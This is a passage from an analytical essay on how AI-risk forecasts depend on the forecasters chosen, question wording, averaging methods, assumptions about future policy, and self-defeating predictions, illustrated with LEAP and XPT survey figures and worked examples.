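Opus 5 gave the lowest of the four forecasts for 2050 (1.5%), and GPT-6 Astra gave the highest (7.5%). The median was 6%, so the other two forecasts must average 6%. Since neither can be above 7.5%, both must be at least 4.5%. Opus 5 was the only model whose forecast was close to those of the human experts.

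This makes the result sensitive to which models qualify. If a model that agreed with Opus 5 replaced GPT-6 Astra, the median would fall from 6% to between 3% and 3.75%.

AIRO also estimates how the risk depends on the pace of AI progress. In September, the models' median forecast for the top score on the index in March 2027 was 176. Each model then forecast the risk again, assuming a higher score that it had given a 25% chance of being exceeded. The forecast probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise the 0.47% to about 0.67%. The multiplier describes how the models' forecasts would change given evidence that AI had progressed quickly. Deliberately speeding up AI wouldn't necessarily raise the risk by the same factor, and the same caution applies to AIRO's preliminary forecasts for policy scenarios.

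Success on ForecastBench may not carry over to these numbers. Cassi AI's specialised system breaks questions into parts, searches for evidence and combines several models, whereas AIRO gives general models a simpler set of research tools. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general models about six months behind specialised ones. ForecastBench also rewards accuracy over short periods, and a system can appear on its main leaderboard 50 days after submitting forecasts.

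The 1.42 multiplier depends on conditional forecasting. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters at conditional forecasting.

AI forecasters also seem to have trouble forecasting AI, as people do. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. In September, OpenAI published its computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. This miss is in the same direction as most human misses about AI capability, though events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, and some experts told Alexander that forecasting AI isn't a special problem. If AIRO's models also underestimate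 progress, their own multiplier implies that their estimates for 2030 are too low. The laboratory trial is a reason for caution about that conclusion, because people there overestimated the harm-related skill of models that had done very well on tests.

Agreement between AI forecasters is not much reassurance either. Astral Codex Ten describes asking two specialised systems how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty slowing AI, enforced by checks on data centers. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. The post's author, who supports such a treaty, found the answers worrying but not persuasive, because the question was so unlike those used to test the systems. AIRO's four models can also read the same web pages, including other people's estimates of AI risk, so shared sources may partly explain their agreement.

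AIRO's estimate of 12.3% for 2100 is almost the same as the 12% from the XPT's AI experts, and nearly six times the superforecasters' 2.13%. The estimates were made four years apart, and the superforecasters might give a higher number today because of the news since then. But AI systems that forecast about as well as superforecasters on short-run questions don't seem to give similarly low estimates of the risk.

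## How do question wording and choice of panel change the numbers?

In the spring of 2026, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. In the same Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 5% if it is rapid. A journalist could report any of these numbers as the risk of an AI disaster. The 62% is about 12 times even the higher of the other two, a larger gap than the eightfold difference between the XPT's AI experts and superforecasters on extinction from AI by 2100.

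The definition also affects who seems most worried. In the XPT, superforecasters gave AI catastrophe a much lower probability than experts did. For LEAP's smaller harm event, superforecasters gave 70%, which was higher than the experts' estimate, and the public gave the lowest probability, 35%.

### Extinction, catastrophe and loss of control

Human extinction is always an existential catastrophe, but the death of 10% of humanity may not be, because the survivors could recover. Disempowerment, in which people permanently lose control over their future, could in principle happen without anyone dying. It would then count as an existential catastrophe on most definitions but not as a catastrophe in the XPT or LEAP. So the probability of existential catastrophe doesn't have to fall between the probabilities of extinction and of 10% of humanity dying, though people sometimes assume it does.

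Forecasts that include loss of control tend to be high. Samotsvety, a forecasting group, gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100.

| Outcome | Who answered | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | LEAP experts | 2050 | 62% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | LEAP experts | 2050 | 1% if AI progress is slow, 5% if rapid |
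| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | XPT AI experts | 2100 | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | XPT AI experts | 2100 | 3% |
| Misaligned AI takes over, if no catastrophe comes before advanced AI | 13 Samotsvety forecasters | 2100 | 25% |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | About 60 self-selected respondents to a survey on AI alignment | 2100 | 25% |

Only comparisons within a panel isolate the effect of the definition. Within panels, the answers differ by a factor of 12 or more for LEAP and four for the XPT's AI experts. The last two rows also come from different people, who may worry more about AI however the question is worded. Some respondents in the last row added that losing power needn't be a catastrophe if human values survive, so people who answered the same question weren't all picturing a terrible outcome.

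Forecasters also have to decide what counts as caused by AI. If terrorists use a chatbot to help design a virus, one forecaster may call the resulting pandemic an AI catastrophe and another a biological one. LEAP's median expert attributed about two-thirds of catastrophic risk this century to AI, assuming rapid AI progress. People who gave AI a larger share argued that it is becoming part of every route to catastrophe, while those who gave it less thought the other routes were dangerous enough without it.

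### Percentages and odds

The format of the answer can affect an estimate even more than the event being forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the probability of human extinction by 2100. When they answered with a percentage, the median was 5%, or 1 in 20. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw the probabilities of ten events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "1 in X", and their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

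Neither number is a good measure of what the public believes. Someone who considers extinction very unlikely may still type 5% because it seems like a small percentage. But 1 in 15 million is also hard to defend, because the XPT's experts and superforecasters put the chance of extinction from natural causes alone at about 1 in 25,000, which is 600 times higher. The follow-up survey both changed the format and added the examples, so it's unclear which change mattered. People may have just decided that extinction was slightly less likely than a newborn becoming president.

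A Forecasting Research Institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought it had probably affected the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. This is a plausible guess, but even an eightfold change in experts' answers due to the format would be as large as the whole gap between experts and superforecasters on extinction from AI.

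Earlier estimates could also have influenced the tournament's participants. The background material on AI risk listed seven, and four of them were 5%. One participant, who gave extinction from AI a 22% chance, suspected that others saw published estimates of around 10% as the most pessimistic view and didn't want to go higher. The list alone can't explain the gap between the groups, because superforecasters saw it too and their median was 0.38%.

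Small changes in wording can also matter when the question doesn't show any probabilities. A large survey of AI researchers got different answers about AI doing every human task than about AI doing every human occupation. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the difference surprised the people who ran the survey.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

LEAP's first survey described three possible levels of AI capability at the end of 2030. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scenarios and summarises them as follows. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people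 at most cognitive and physical tasks and can do years of research in months or even days.

Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance, and the announcement of the results added a 28% chance for the slow one. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI. In November 2025, a critic objected that the report had left out the words "best match" and that a predicted share of votes is not a probability.

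The first objection matters because panelists had to choose one of the three scenarios, even if none of them fitted. Suppose a forecaster has these beliefs about the end of 2030:

| State of AI | Her probability | Best match |
|---|---|---|
| Falls short of the slow scenario | 30% | Slow |
| Reaches the slow scenario and stays closest to it | 20% | Slow |
| Is closest to the moderate scenario | 35% | Moderate |
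| Is closest to the rapid scenario but falls short of it | 10% | Rapid |
| Reaches the rapid scenario | 5% | Rapid |

She gives the rapid scenario a 15% chance of being the best match but a 5% chance of happening. She gives the slow scenario a 50% chance of being the best match, but in most of those cases AI never reaches the level it describes.

The critic also worried that calling the least advanced scenario "slow" would lead people to expect too much, and put the chance of all its capabilities arriving by 2030 at far less than 1 in 1,000. The scenario's software capabilities already look much less ambitious now that METR has reported a three-hour time horizon, in May 2026.

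The second objection is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a panelist gives the rapid scenario a 20% chance of being the best match. If it is, she expects 90% of the panel to choose it. If it isn't, she expects 10% to choose it anyway. The share she should expect on average is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

The survey scored answers by squared error, so her best answer is 26%. If it had used the absolute difference between forecast and result, her best answer would have been 10%, the share she expects in four cases out of five. Her probability is 20% under either scoring rule. A panelist who was certain that 26% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, whatever happened, would also answer 26%.

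At least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the question. Others probably misread it too, so it isn't clear what the 23% measures.

A co-author of the report, writing in a personal capacity, agreed that the results should say "best match" and promised to make the correction, but defended the question itself. The survey had told panelists that people could reasonably disagree about what counted as slow or rapid, and adding more scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey. Some panelists thought that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

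The institute asked about votes because it can count them in 2030, whereas people may never agree on which scenario came true. Karger added that even a panelist who will call any future "rapid" is useful, because he can still predict well what his colleagues will say.

By early December 2025, the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to consider the rapid scenario the closest match. Karger thought the problem did not greatly affect the report's main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. This is fair, since the problem concerned one question out of 18. But that question was one of the few about AI progress as a whole, and the announcement had used it to show how fast experts expected progress to be.

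A survey can avoid the second problem by asking for the probability directly, as Karger and colleagues did in their study of the economy. Economists on average gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress. Respondents still had to choose the scenario that fitted best overall, so the first problem applies to this number.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. This is a clear question about a vote, and the median expert answered 80%. The institute also reports a median date of 2050, but that date assumes that the panel will agree at some point. Multiplying the two medians, which is only a rough guide, gives

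80% × 50% = 40% by 2050

The date by which agreement is as likely as not would be about 2057.

### Who takes part and how hard they try

About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. People in that movement have worried about AI for years, so a panel with fewer of them would probably have had a lower median risk estimate. The lower estimate wouldn't necessarily be more accurate, because people may have joined the movement after studying the risk and finding it serious.

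Choosing people for their forecasting record doesn't solve this problem. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, points out that Samotsvety, his own group, expects more dramatic change from AI than the superforecasters the institute chose. Two surveys that overlapped in early 2026 also got different answers about the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. The median economist in Karger and colleagues' study gave the rapid scenario 10%, while the median economist on LEAP gave it 20%. Karger and colleagues suggest that the difference may reflect who took part or when they answered.

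A panel can also change after recruitment. More experts than superforecasters dropped out of the XPT, though the medians barely changed. But in a survey at the end of the tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%, compared with 0.38% in the tournament itself.

Several XPT participants have written about their experience online, mostly under pseudonyms. One said only about a third of his team joined the discussion, and that a teammate thought humanity couldn't die out unless God decided to end the world. He believed the organisers had counted him as a superforecaster, although he didn't think he was one. Another remembered people giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which can't be right. Others had a better time, and one thought most of the best discussions came in the later stages.

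These stories come from people who chose to tell them, and a median can stay about the same even when a fair number of answers are careless. Suppose that 10 of the 88 superforecasters had typed something close to zero without thinking. Removing them would move the median from between the 44th and 45th lowest answers to between the 49th and 50th. The median would change much only if those answers were far apart.

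Copying does more damage, because it makes a panel seem to contain more independent opinions than it does. A biology expert said he went along with everyone else's numbers on AI because he had little to add. Another participant recalled that about an eighth of his group had borrowed the structure of a well-known published estimate and filled in their own numbers.

The tournament had 59 questions open for debate, and the organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15. One superforecaster would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. He also couldn't get sceptics to look closely enough at recent AI progress to see why he didn't consider it hype. A sceptic complained that many of those worried about AI understood machine learning only superficially.

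### Combining the answers

Even with the same question and the same people, the result depends on how the organiser combines the forecasts. Suppose five people give AI extinction probabilities of 0.01%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 50%. The mean is their sum divided by five, and the median is the middle one. To use the geometric mean of odds, the organiser converts each probability *p* into odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root, and converts the result back into a probability.

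| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | 12.5% | 2% | 1.6% |
| Highest rises from 50% to 90% | 20.5% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Lowest falls from 0.01% to 0.0001% | 12.5% | 2% | 0.6% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest forecast. The geometric mean is sensitive to very low forecasts, and a single forecast of 0% makes it zero. In the XPT, at least one superforecaster gave exactly 0% to extinction from AI by 2030, and another gave 21.9% in the first stage. Even if everyone else had said 0%, that 21.9% would have produced a mean of about 0.25%, which is 2,500 times the final median of 0.0001%.

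The right way to combine estimates depends on why people disagree. If they are all making noisy guesses about the same number and tend to be wrong by some factor, the geometric mean of odds is a sensible way to cancel out their errors. It is the wrong choice for someone who thinks one of two estimates is correct but doesn't know which. Suppose 1% of the bulbs are faulty in half of a factory's boxes and 40% are faulty in the other half, and the boxes look the same. A bulb from a random box has a 20.5% chance of being faulty, which is the ordinary mean. The geometric mean of odds gives 7.6%, and anyone who offered bets at those odds would lose money on average.

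The choice of average can change the result a lot. One analysis combined forecasts of the steps that could lead to a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. The geometric mean of odds gave a risk of 1.6%, while the ordinary mean of the same results was 9.65%. The analyst preferred to show the whole distribution. This is also good practice for surveys, because a median of 2% can describe a panel where everyone says 2% or one where almost half the members expect disaster.

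### Asking about disempowerment

Sempere finds the term "existential risk" ambiguous, and reports that a colleague knew of at least five definitions of human-level AI. An organiser can leave such terms loose and accept that forecasters will interpret them differently, or spend a lot of effort defining them precisely, and Sempere likes neither option.

A precise definition can also miss what people wanted to know. LEAP asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. On June 12, 2026, days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that this didn't count because the models were already out.

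Disempowerment is even harder to define in a forecasting question. Suppose a question asks whether AI will make most major government decisions by 2060, and by then a cabinet approves whatever its AI system recommends. If the question is about legal authority, it would resolve as no, because the ministers can still legally refuse. It would resolve as yes if it is about how often they follow the advice, even if they could stop at any time and follow it only because they find it good. Disempowerment depends on whether the ministers could take back control if they wanted to, and an observer may not be able to tell unless they try.

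Sempere suggests asking several overlapping questions and combining the answers into an index, though he thinks "disempowering humanity" would remain very ambiguous. For this example, the questions might cover how often ministers reject the system's advice, whether they have ever switched it off for a week, and whether anyone else could do its work. Forecasters could predict the answers, but someone would still have to decide how much weight each answer gets. A future panel could make that decision, but forecasters would then be predicting the panel's opinion, as they were with LEAP's scenarios.

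## What does a risk forecast assume about future policy?

Two forecasters can agree on how dangerous AI is and still give very different probabilities of catastrophe, because they expect different things from governments. Suppose Maya and Tom both think an AI catastrophe by 2100 has a 10% chance without a strong safety policy and a 2% chance with one. Maya thinks there is a 10% chance that governments will adopt the policy, and Tom thinks there is a 90% chance. Their overall forecasts are:

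Maya: 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.2%

Tom: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%

Anyone who saw only these totals would probably think Maya considers the technology over three times as dangerous as Tom does. Totals can also hide a real disagreement. Someone who thinks the risk is 2.8% whatever governments do would seem to agree with Tom, but would see no point in a policy that Tom thinks removes four-fifths of the risk.

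So "the risk is 10%" can mean at least three things. The table gives Maya's and Tom's numbers for each meaning. The 15% in the last row is invented.

| Reading | What it assumes | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged over expected policy | Governments and companies do whatever the forecaster expects, weighted by probability | 9.2% | 2.8% |
| If current policy continues | Today's laws and company practices stay in place, and nobody adds to them | 10% | 10% |
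| If nobody acts | Nobody responds to the danger, even with powers they already have | 15% | 15% |

The last two readings are easy to confuse. Some LEAP forecasters pointed out that the EU's AI Act would give officials new powers over AI models from August 2026. A forecast that assumes current policy must allow for officials using those powers, while a forecast for a world where nobody acts assumes that officials never use them.

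Forecasts are easier to interpret when forecasters say which reading they mean. In *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, the philosopher Toby Ord says his estimates allow for people coming to take the risks seriously, and would be substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual. He compares humanity's position to Russian roulette with two bullets, one of which he expects people to remove in time. With six chambers, that would halve the risk from one in three to one in six. Quoting one in six as the risk under business as usual would halve his estimate for that case.

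### Asking the same experts twice

Researchers can also ask experts to estimate the risk under more than one policy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study that did this with 272 AI experts in late 2025. In a Delphi study, people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts estimated the probability that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause a catastrophe by late 2030. The threshold for a catastrophe was much lower than in the XPT or LEAP. A million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy would be enough.

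Under "business as usual", organisations and governments keep doing what they do now but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Source of catastrophe | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
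| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, but only five were above 10% with mitigations. Each estimate assumes a policy scenario, so forecasting what will happen also requires estimating how likely the mitigations are. Someone who agreed with the panel's estimates for dangerous capabilities and gave the mitigations a 30% chance would put the overall risk from those capabilities at about 19%.

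The survey described the mitigations in one sentence. Saeri and colleagues kept it short because they worried that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would sway the answers without meaning much to the experts. They acknowledge that the experts may therefore have imagined different policies. If one expert pictured voluntary testing and another pictured compulsory licences, the difference between the columns doesn't measure the effect of either policy. Comparing particular interventions requires more detailed questions.

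### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Forecasters have to predict policy, but their forecasts can also change it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example of a self-defeating forecast. Officials see a forecast that Covid infections will rise and respond with social distancing or vaccination, which keeps infections low and makes the forecast wrong.

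Sometimes no forecast can be right, because the forecast itself affects policy. Suppose the risk is 2% with Maya and Tom's strong policy and 10% without it. Governments will adopt the policy if a respected panel puts the risk above 5%, and won't otherwise. Any forecast above 5% will then be too high, because governments will act on it, and any other forecast will be too low, however much the panel knows.

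The trouble here comes from the sharp threshold. Suppose instead that the chance of the policy rises steadily, from zero if the panel says 0% to certainty if it says 10%. A forecast *F* then gives the policy a probability of 10*F*, and it is correct if

*F* = 10% − 8% × 10*F*, so *F* = 5.6%

If the panel publishes that forecast, governments have a 56% chance of acting, which makes the overall risk 5.6%. The panel can publish 5.6% and still be right, provided it knows how governments will respond.

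Suppose that Maya warns about AI, governments adopt the policy, and no catastrophe happens by 2100. This outcome barely counts against her forecast, though a sceptic who always put the risk at 0.5%, with or without the policy, might say it proves her wrong. She gave a 98% chance of no catastrophe under the policy and the sceptic gave 99.5%, so the outcome favors the sceptic by a factor of only 1.015. If governments had not adopted the policy and there had still been no catastrophe, the factor would have been only 1.11.

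Maya can't claim that the outcome proves her right, either. By her own numbers, there was a 90% chance of no catastrophe without the policy. If the policy can prevent catastrophes but never cause them, it prevents one in 8% of cases, and 98% of cases end quietly. The chance that it prevented a catastrophe in this one is therefore

8 / 98 = 8.2%

Cutting the risk from 10% to 2% could still have been well worth doing, but even someone who accepted all of Maya's numbers should think this century would probably have been fine without the reduction.

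The dispute would be easier to test if the forecasters wrote down which policy each forecast assumes and what they expect people to find along the way. Recording the assumption would prevent anyone from later grading Maya's 10% as a forecast for a world with the policy. Suppose the policy requires inspections of 20 leading AI systems before release. Maya expects inspectors to find a dangerous flaw in 30% of them, and the sceptic expects 3%. If flaws occur independently, finding exactly five flawed systems is about 750 times as likely under Maya's forecast as under the sceptic's, and finding none is about 680 times as likely under the sceptic's forecast as under Maya's.

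This would settle who was right about the flaws, but not whether those flaws would have caused a catastrophe if the systems had been released without fixes. Systems released without inspection would provide some evidence on that if they were similar to the inspected ones.

### How climate risk fell

Climate change shows why it helps to keep the parts of a forecast separate. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord divides the problem into how much carbon people emit, how much warming that causes, and how much damage the warming does. He reports that the existential risk from climate change has fallen since he wrote his book, for two different reasons.

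Emissions are lower than many people feared. The world now seems headed for somewhere between the lowest two of four standard emissions pathways, while many of the direst predictions assumed the highest. Ord partly credits people's response to the threat.

The other concerns climate sensitivity, roughly the warming that would result from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. When Ord wrote the book, the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, considered a value between 1.5°C and 4.5°C likely, which left about a one in six chance of a higher one. Much of the existential risk came from that possibility. The panel has since narrowed the likely range to 2.5°C to 4°C, and gives a 95% chance that the value is below 5°C. Scientists learned that this part of the danger had probably been smaller all along, and no one's actions had reduced it.

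A single forecast of climate disaster would mix these two changes, but forecasts for separate emissions pathways keep them apart. Suppose a scientist predicts 4.5°C of warming with high emissions and 3°C with low emissions. If emissions turn out low and the world warms by 2°C, her forecast was 1°C too high. It would be unfair to use her high-emissions forecast and say she was off by 2.5°C. That forecast remains untested, though the error in her low-emissions forecast is a reason to doubt it.

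We can't tell from the record how much of the effort to cut emissions was necessary. Cheaper solar power and gas might have replaced much of the coal anyway, and nobody can observe emissions in a world that ignored the problem. The lower estimate of sensitivity doesn't show that the effort was a mistake, because a one in six chance of a value above 4.5°C was a good reason to act when people had to decide.

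### Scoring forecasts that change the outcome

Boeken and colleagues call a forecast correct if it matches the probability of the event after the forecast has had its effect, so the panel facing the 5% threshold had no correct answer. Conditional forecasts solve this problem. If the panel says the risk is 10% without the policy and 2% with it, both forecasts can remain correct whatever governments do next.

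This works only if the forecast affects the outcome entirely through the policy. If publishing the 10% also frightens companies into testing their systems more carefully, the risk without the policy will no longer be 10%. The panel would then have to give a separate forecast for each combination of government policy and company behavior. The method also requires that nothing else influence both the policy and the outcome.

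A conditional forecast is *observationally correct* if it gives the right probability for every action that could still happen once the forecast is out. It is *counterfactually correct* if it gives the right probability for the actions that the forecast has ruled out. If the panel's forecast makes governments certain to adopt the policy, it is observationally correct if the 2% is right and counterfactually correct if the 10% is right.

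A forecaster who wants a good score may have a reason to lie about the action that won't be taken. The earlier proof that the Brier score is proper works by splitting the expected score into two terms, (*p* − *q*)² and *q*(1 − *q*), where *p* is the stated probability and *q* is the forecaster's belief. Honesty was the best strategy because the forecaster could affect only the first term. When a forecast influences policy, she can also affect the second term by steering people towards an outcome that is easier to predict.

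Suppose a government will adopt a costly policy only if a forecaster reports that it would cut the risk by at least ten percentage points. The forecaster believes the risk is 10% without the policy and 2% with it.

| Forecast without the policy | Forecast with it | What the government does | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (honest) | 2% | Nothing | 0.09 |
| 20% (exaggerated) | 2% | Adopts the policy | 0.02 |

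Lower Brier scores are better, so the forecaster can improve hers by exaggerating. She is then scored only on the 2%, which she reported honestly, and nobody checks the 20%. The same incentive can lead to a worse decision. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a decision-maker chooses between an option with a 50% chance of success and one with a 25% chance. An honest forecaster can expect a Brier score of 0.25. If she says that the better option has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker picks the worse one, whose outcome is easier to predict, and her expected score improves to 0.19.

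They also prove that changing the scoring formula can't solve the problem in general. For any ordinary scoring rule that meets some mild conditions, people could respond to forecasts in a way that makes a false forecast score best, even when forecasts are scored only on the action people took.

Their remedies therefore change more than the scoring formula. One is to pay the forecaster according to how good the outcome is for the decision-maker, plus a small bonus for accuracy. If the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best in the forecast, the forecaster gains nothing by misleading them. The bonus must be small enough that the forecaster can't profit by causing a worse decision. For AI risk, however, the main payment would have to wait until the outcome was known.

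Another remedy is to remove the part of the score that reflects how hard the event was to predict, leaving only (*p* − *q*)², where *q* is now the true probability given the action people took. The grader has to estimate this squared difference from repeated cases, with at least two for each action. That could work for inspections of AI systems but not for a single catastrophe. A third method, from earlier research, chooses actions at random, with some chance of each, and gives more weight to scores for actions that were unlikely to be chosen. Few people would want a government to set its policy on catastrophic risk this way.

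Covid forecasters have sometimes avoided the problem by predicting only a short time ahead, before new health measures could make much difference. Forecasts of the AI milestones discussed earlier, which are six to 24 months away, partly avoid it for the same reason, though governments can now act on a new model within days.

### What LEAP's forecasters assumed

LEAP's 2026 risk survey asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe under slow and under rapid AI progress. These are the experts' medians, alongside their overall forecasts.

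| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

The Forecasting Research Institute reports a roughly fivefold increase in risk from slow to rapid progress. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The scenarios specify what AI can do by 2030, but forecasters had to predict for themselves how governments would respond. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. So part of the fivefold increase reflects forecasters' predictions about how slowly institutions would react.

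Forecasters disagreed about whether harm from AI would escalate to killing 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. This is plausible if the disasters come early enough. The median expert gave LEAP's smaller harm event a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it happened, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying these medians gives roughly a 16% chance of such a warning by 2031. Rapid AI progress would presumably bring the warning sooner, but would also leave less time to write the rules.

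If smaller disasters do lead to new rules, such a disaster can raise or lower a risk forecast. Suppose an AI error causes a blackout that kills 60 people. Maya and Tom both decide that AI is more dangerous than they thought, and raise their risk estimates from 10% to 12% without the policy and from 2% to 2.4% with it. They also raise their probability that the policy will be adopted, Maya from 10% to 60% and Tom from 90% to 95%. As a result, Maya's overall forecast falls from 9.2% to about 6.2%, while Tom's rises from 2.8% to about 2.9%.

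Maya: 0.6 × 2.4% + 0.4 × 12% = 6.2%, down from 9.2%

Tom: 0.95 × 2.4% + 0.05 × 12% = 2.9%, up from 2.8%

Maya's overall forecast falls by a third after the accident, even though she now thinks AI is more dangerous. A newspaper that tracked only that number would wrongly report that the accident had reassured her about AI.

### A government order that didn't count

LEAP asked forecasters about governments restricting the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median forecast was 50% by 2030 among both superforecasters and experts. The experts also gave 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Forecasters who expected an early restriction saw Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model as evidence that AI was already dangerous enough to prompt one. Those who expected it later argued that voluntary restraint by companies makes government action less necessary, and that governments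 usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company can release it.

The survey closed on June 10, 2026. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the day before, according to Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access. The order covered foreigners living in the US and even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government mostly lifted the restrictions after about three weeks, once Anthropic had added safeguards, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

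The order came three days too late to count. If the government had sent it on Monday, before the release, the question might have resolved as yes, four years before the median date, though someone would still have had to decide whether an export control citing national security is a restriction on safety grounds.

The next case had the right timing but may not have counted as a restriction. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government wanted OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. On July 8, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government had agreed to a wide release after further tests,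 and described this in its headline as lifting "restrictions". Forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether a request is a restriction when the company feels it has to accept. The institute said it would watch the news about GPT-5.6 to see whether the government's actions met its criteria.

The institute was right to apply its criteria as written, since changing them after the event would make the forecasts impossible to score fairly. But the ruling creates a problem for anyone who used the question as a condition in a risk forecast. Suppose a forecaster had put the risk of catastrophe at 2% if a government restricted an initial release by 2030 and 10% if none did. She chose 10% because she assumed that governments in the second case would do nothing. After June 12, the answer was still no, even though a government had just taken a model away from what Anthropic called "hundreds of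 millions of people". Her 10% now also has to cover cases where governments act forcefully after release, so it should probably be lower. A condition closer to what she cared about would have been whether a government had kept a leading model off the market for at least a week, before or after its release.

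## Can forecasts show which interventions would reduce risk?

Even a forecaster who picks the right condition and knows all the relevant probabilities can make a good policy look harmful. Suppose 30% of possible worlds are dangerous, meaning that AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe there without a certain safety policy. In the other, benign worlds the chance is 1%. The policy halves the risk everywhere, to 10% in dangerous worlds and 0.5% in benign ones. Governments tend to notice danger, so they adopt the policy in 80% of dangerous worlds but only 20% of benign ones. In 1,000 such worlds, we should expect:

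| Governments' choice | Dangerous worlds | Benign worlds | Catastrophes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the policy | 240 | 140 | 24 + 0.7 = 24.7 | 6.5% |
| Don't adopt it | 60 | 560 | 12 + 5.6 = 17.6 | 2.8% |

The conditional forecasts, 6.5% with the policy and 2.8% without it, are correct, but anyone who compared them would think the policy more than doubles the risk. The policy looks harmful because 63% of the worlds that adopt it are already dangerous, compared with 10% of the worlds that don't. For much the same reason, people who take heart medicine have more heart attacks than people who don't.

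A minister deciding whether to adopt the policy needs a causal forecast, which is the probability of a catastrophe if the minister adopted it and changed nothing else. We should expect 33.5 catastrophes if all 1,000 worlds had the policy and 67 if none had it, so the causal forecasts are 3.35% with the policy and 6.7% without it.

The error can also make a policy look more effective than it is. Suppose governments adopted this policy in 20% of dangerous worlds and 80% of benign ones, perhaps because competent governments both prevent danger and pass sensible laws. The conditional forecasts would then be 1.4% with the policy and 13% without it, so the policy would seem to remove about nine-tenths of the risk.

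One remedy is to ask about the background conditions too. A forecaster who gives separate answers for dangerous and benign worlds will report that the policy halves the risk in each, and weighting those answers 30 to 70 gives the causal forecasts. Alexander suggests that AI forecasters could do this on a larger scale than people can. Ten yes-or-no background conditions produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel, but someone using AI could cover them by spending more money. He knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but he doesn't know of any studies of how well it works.

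The forecaster still has to think of the right conditions and leave out the wrong ones. For example, if the policy works by preventing accidents, comparing worlds with the same number of accidents will make it look useless.

### Scoring a forecast whose condition fails

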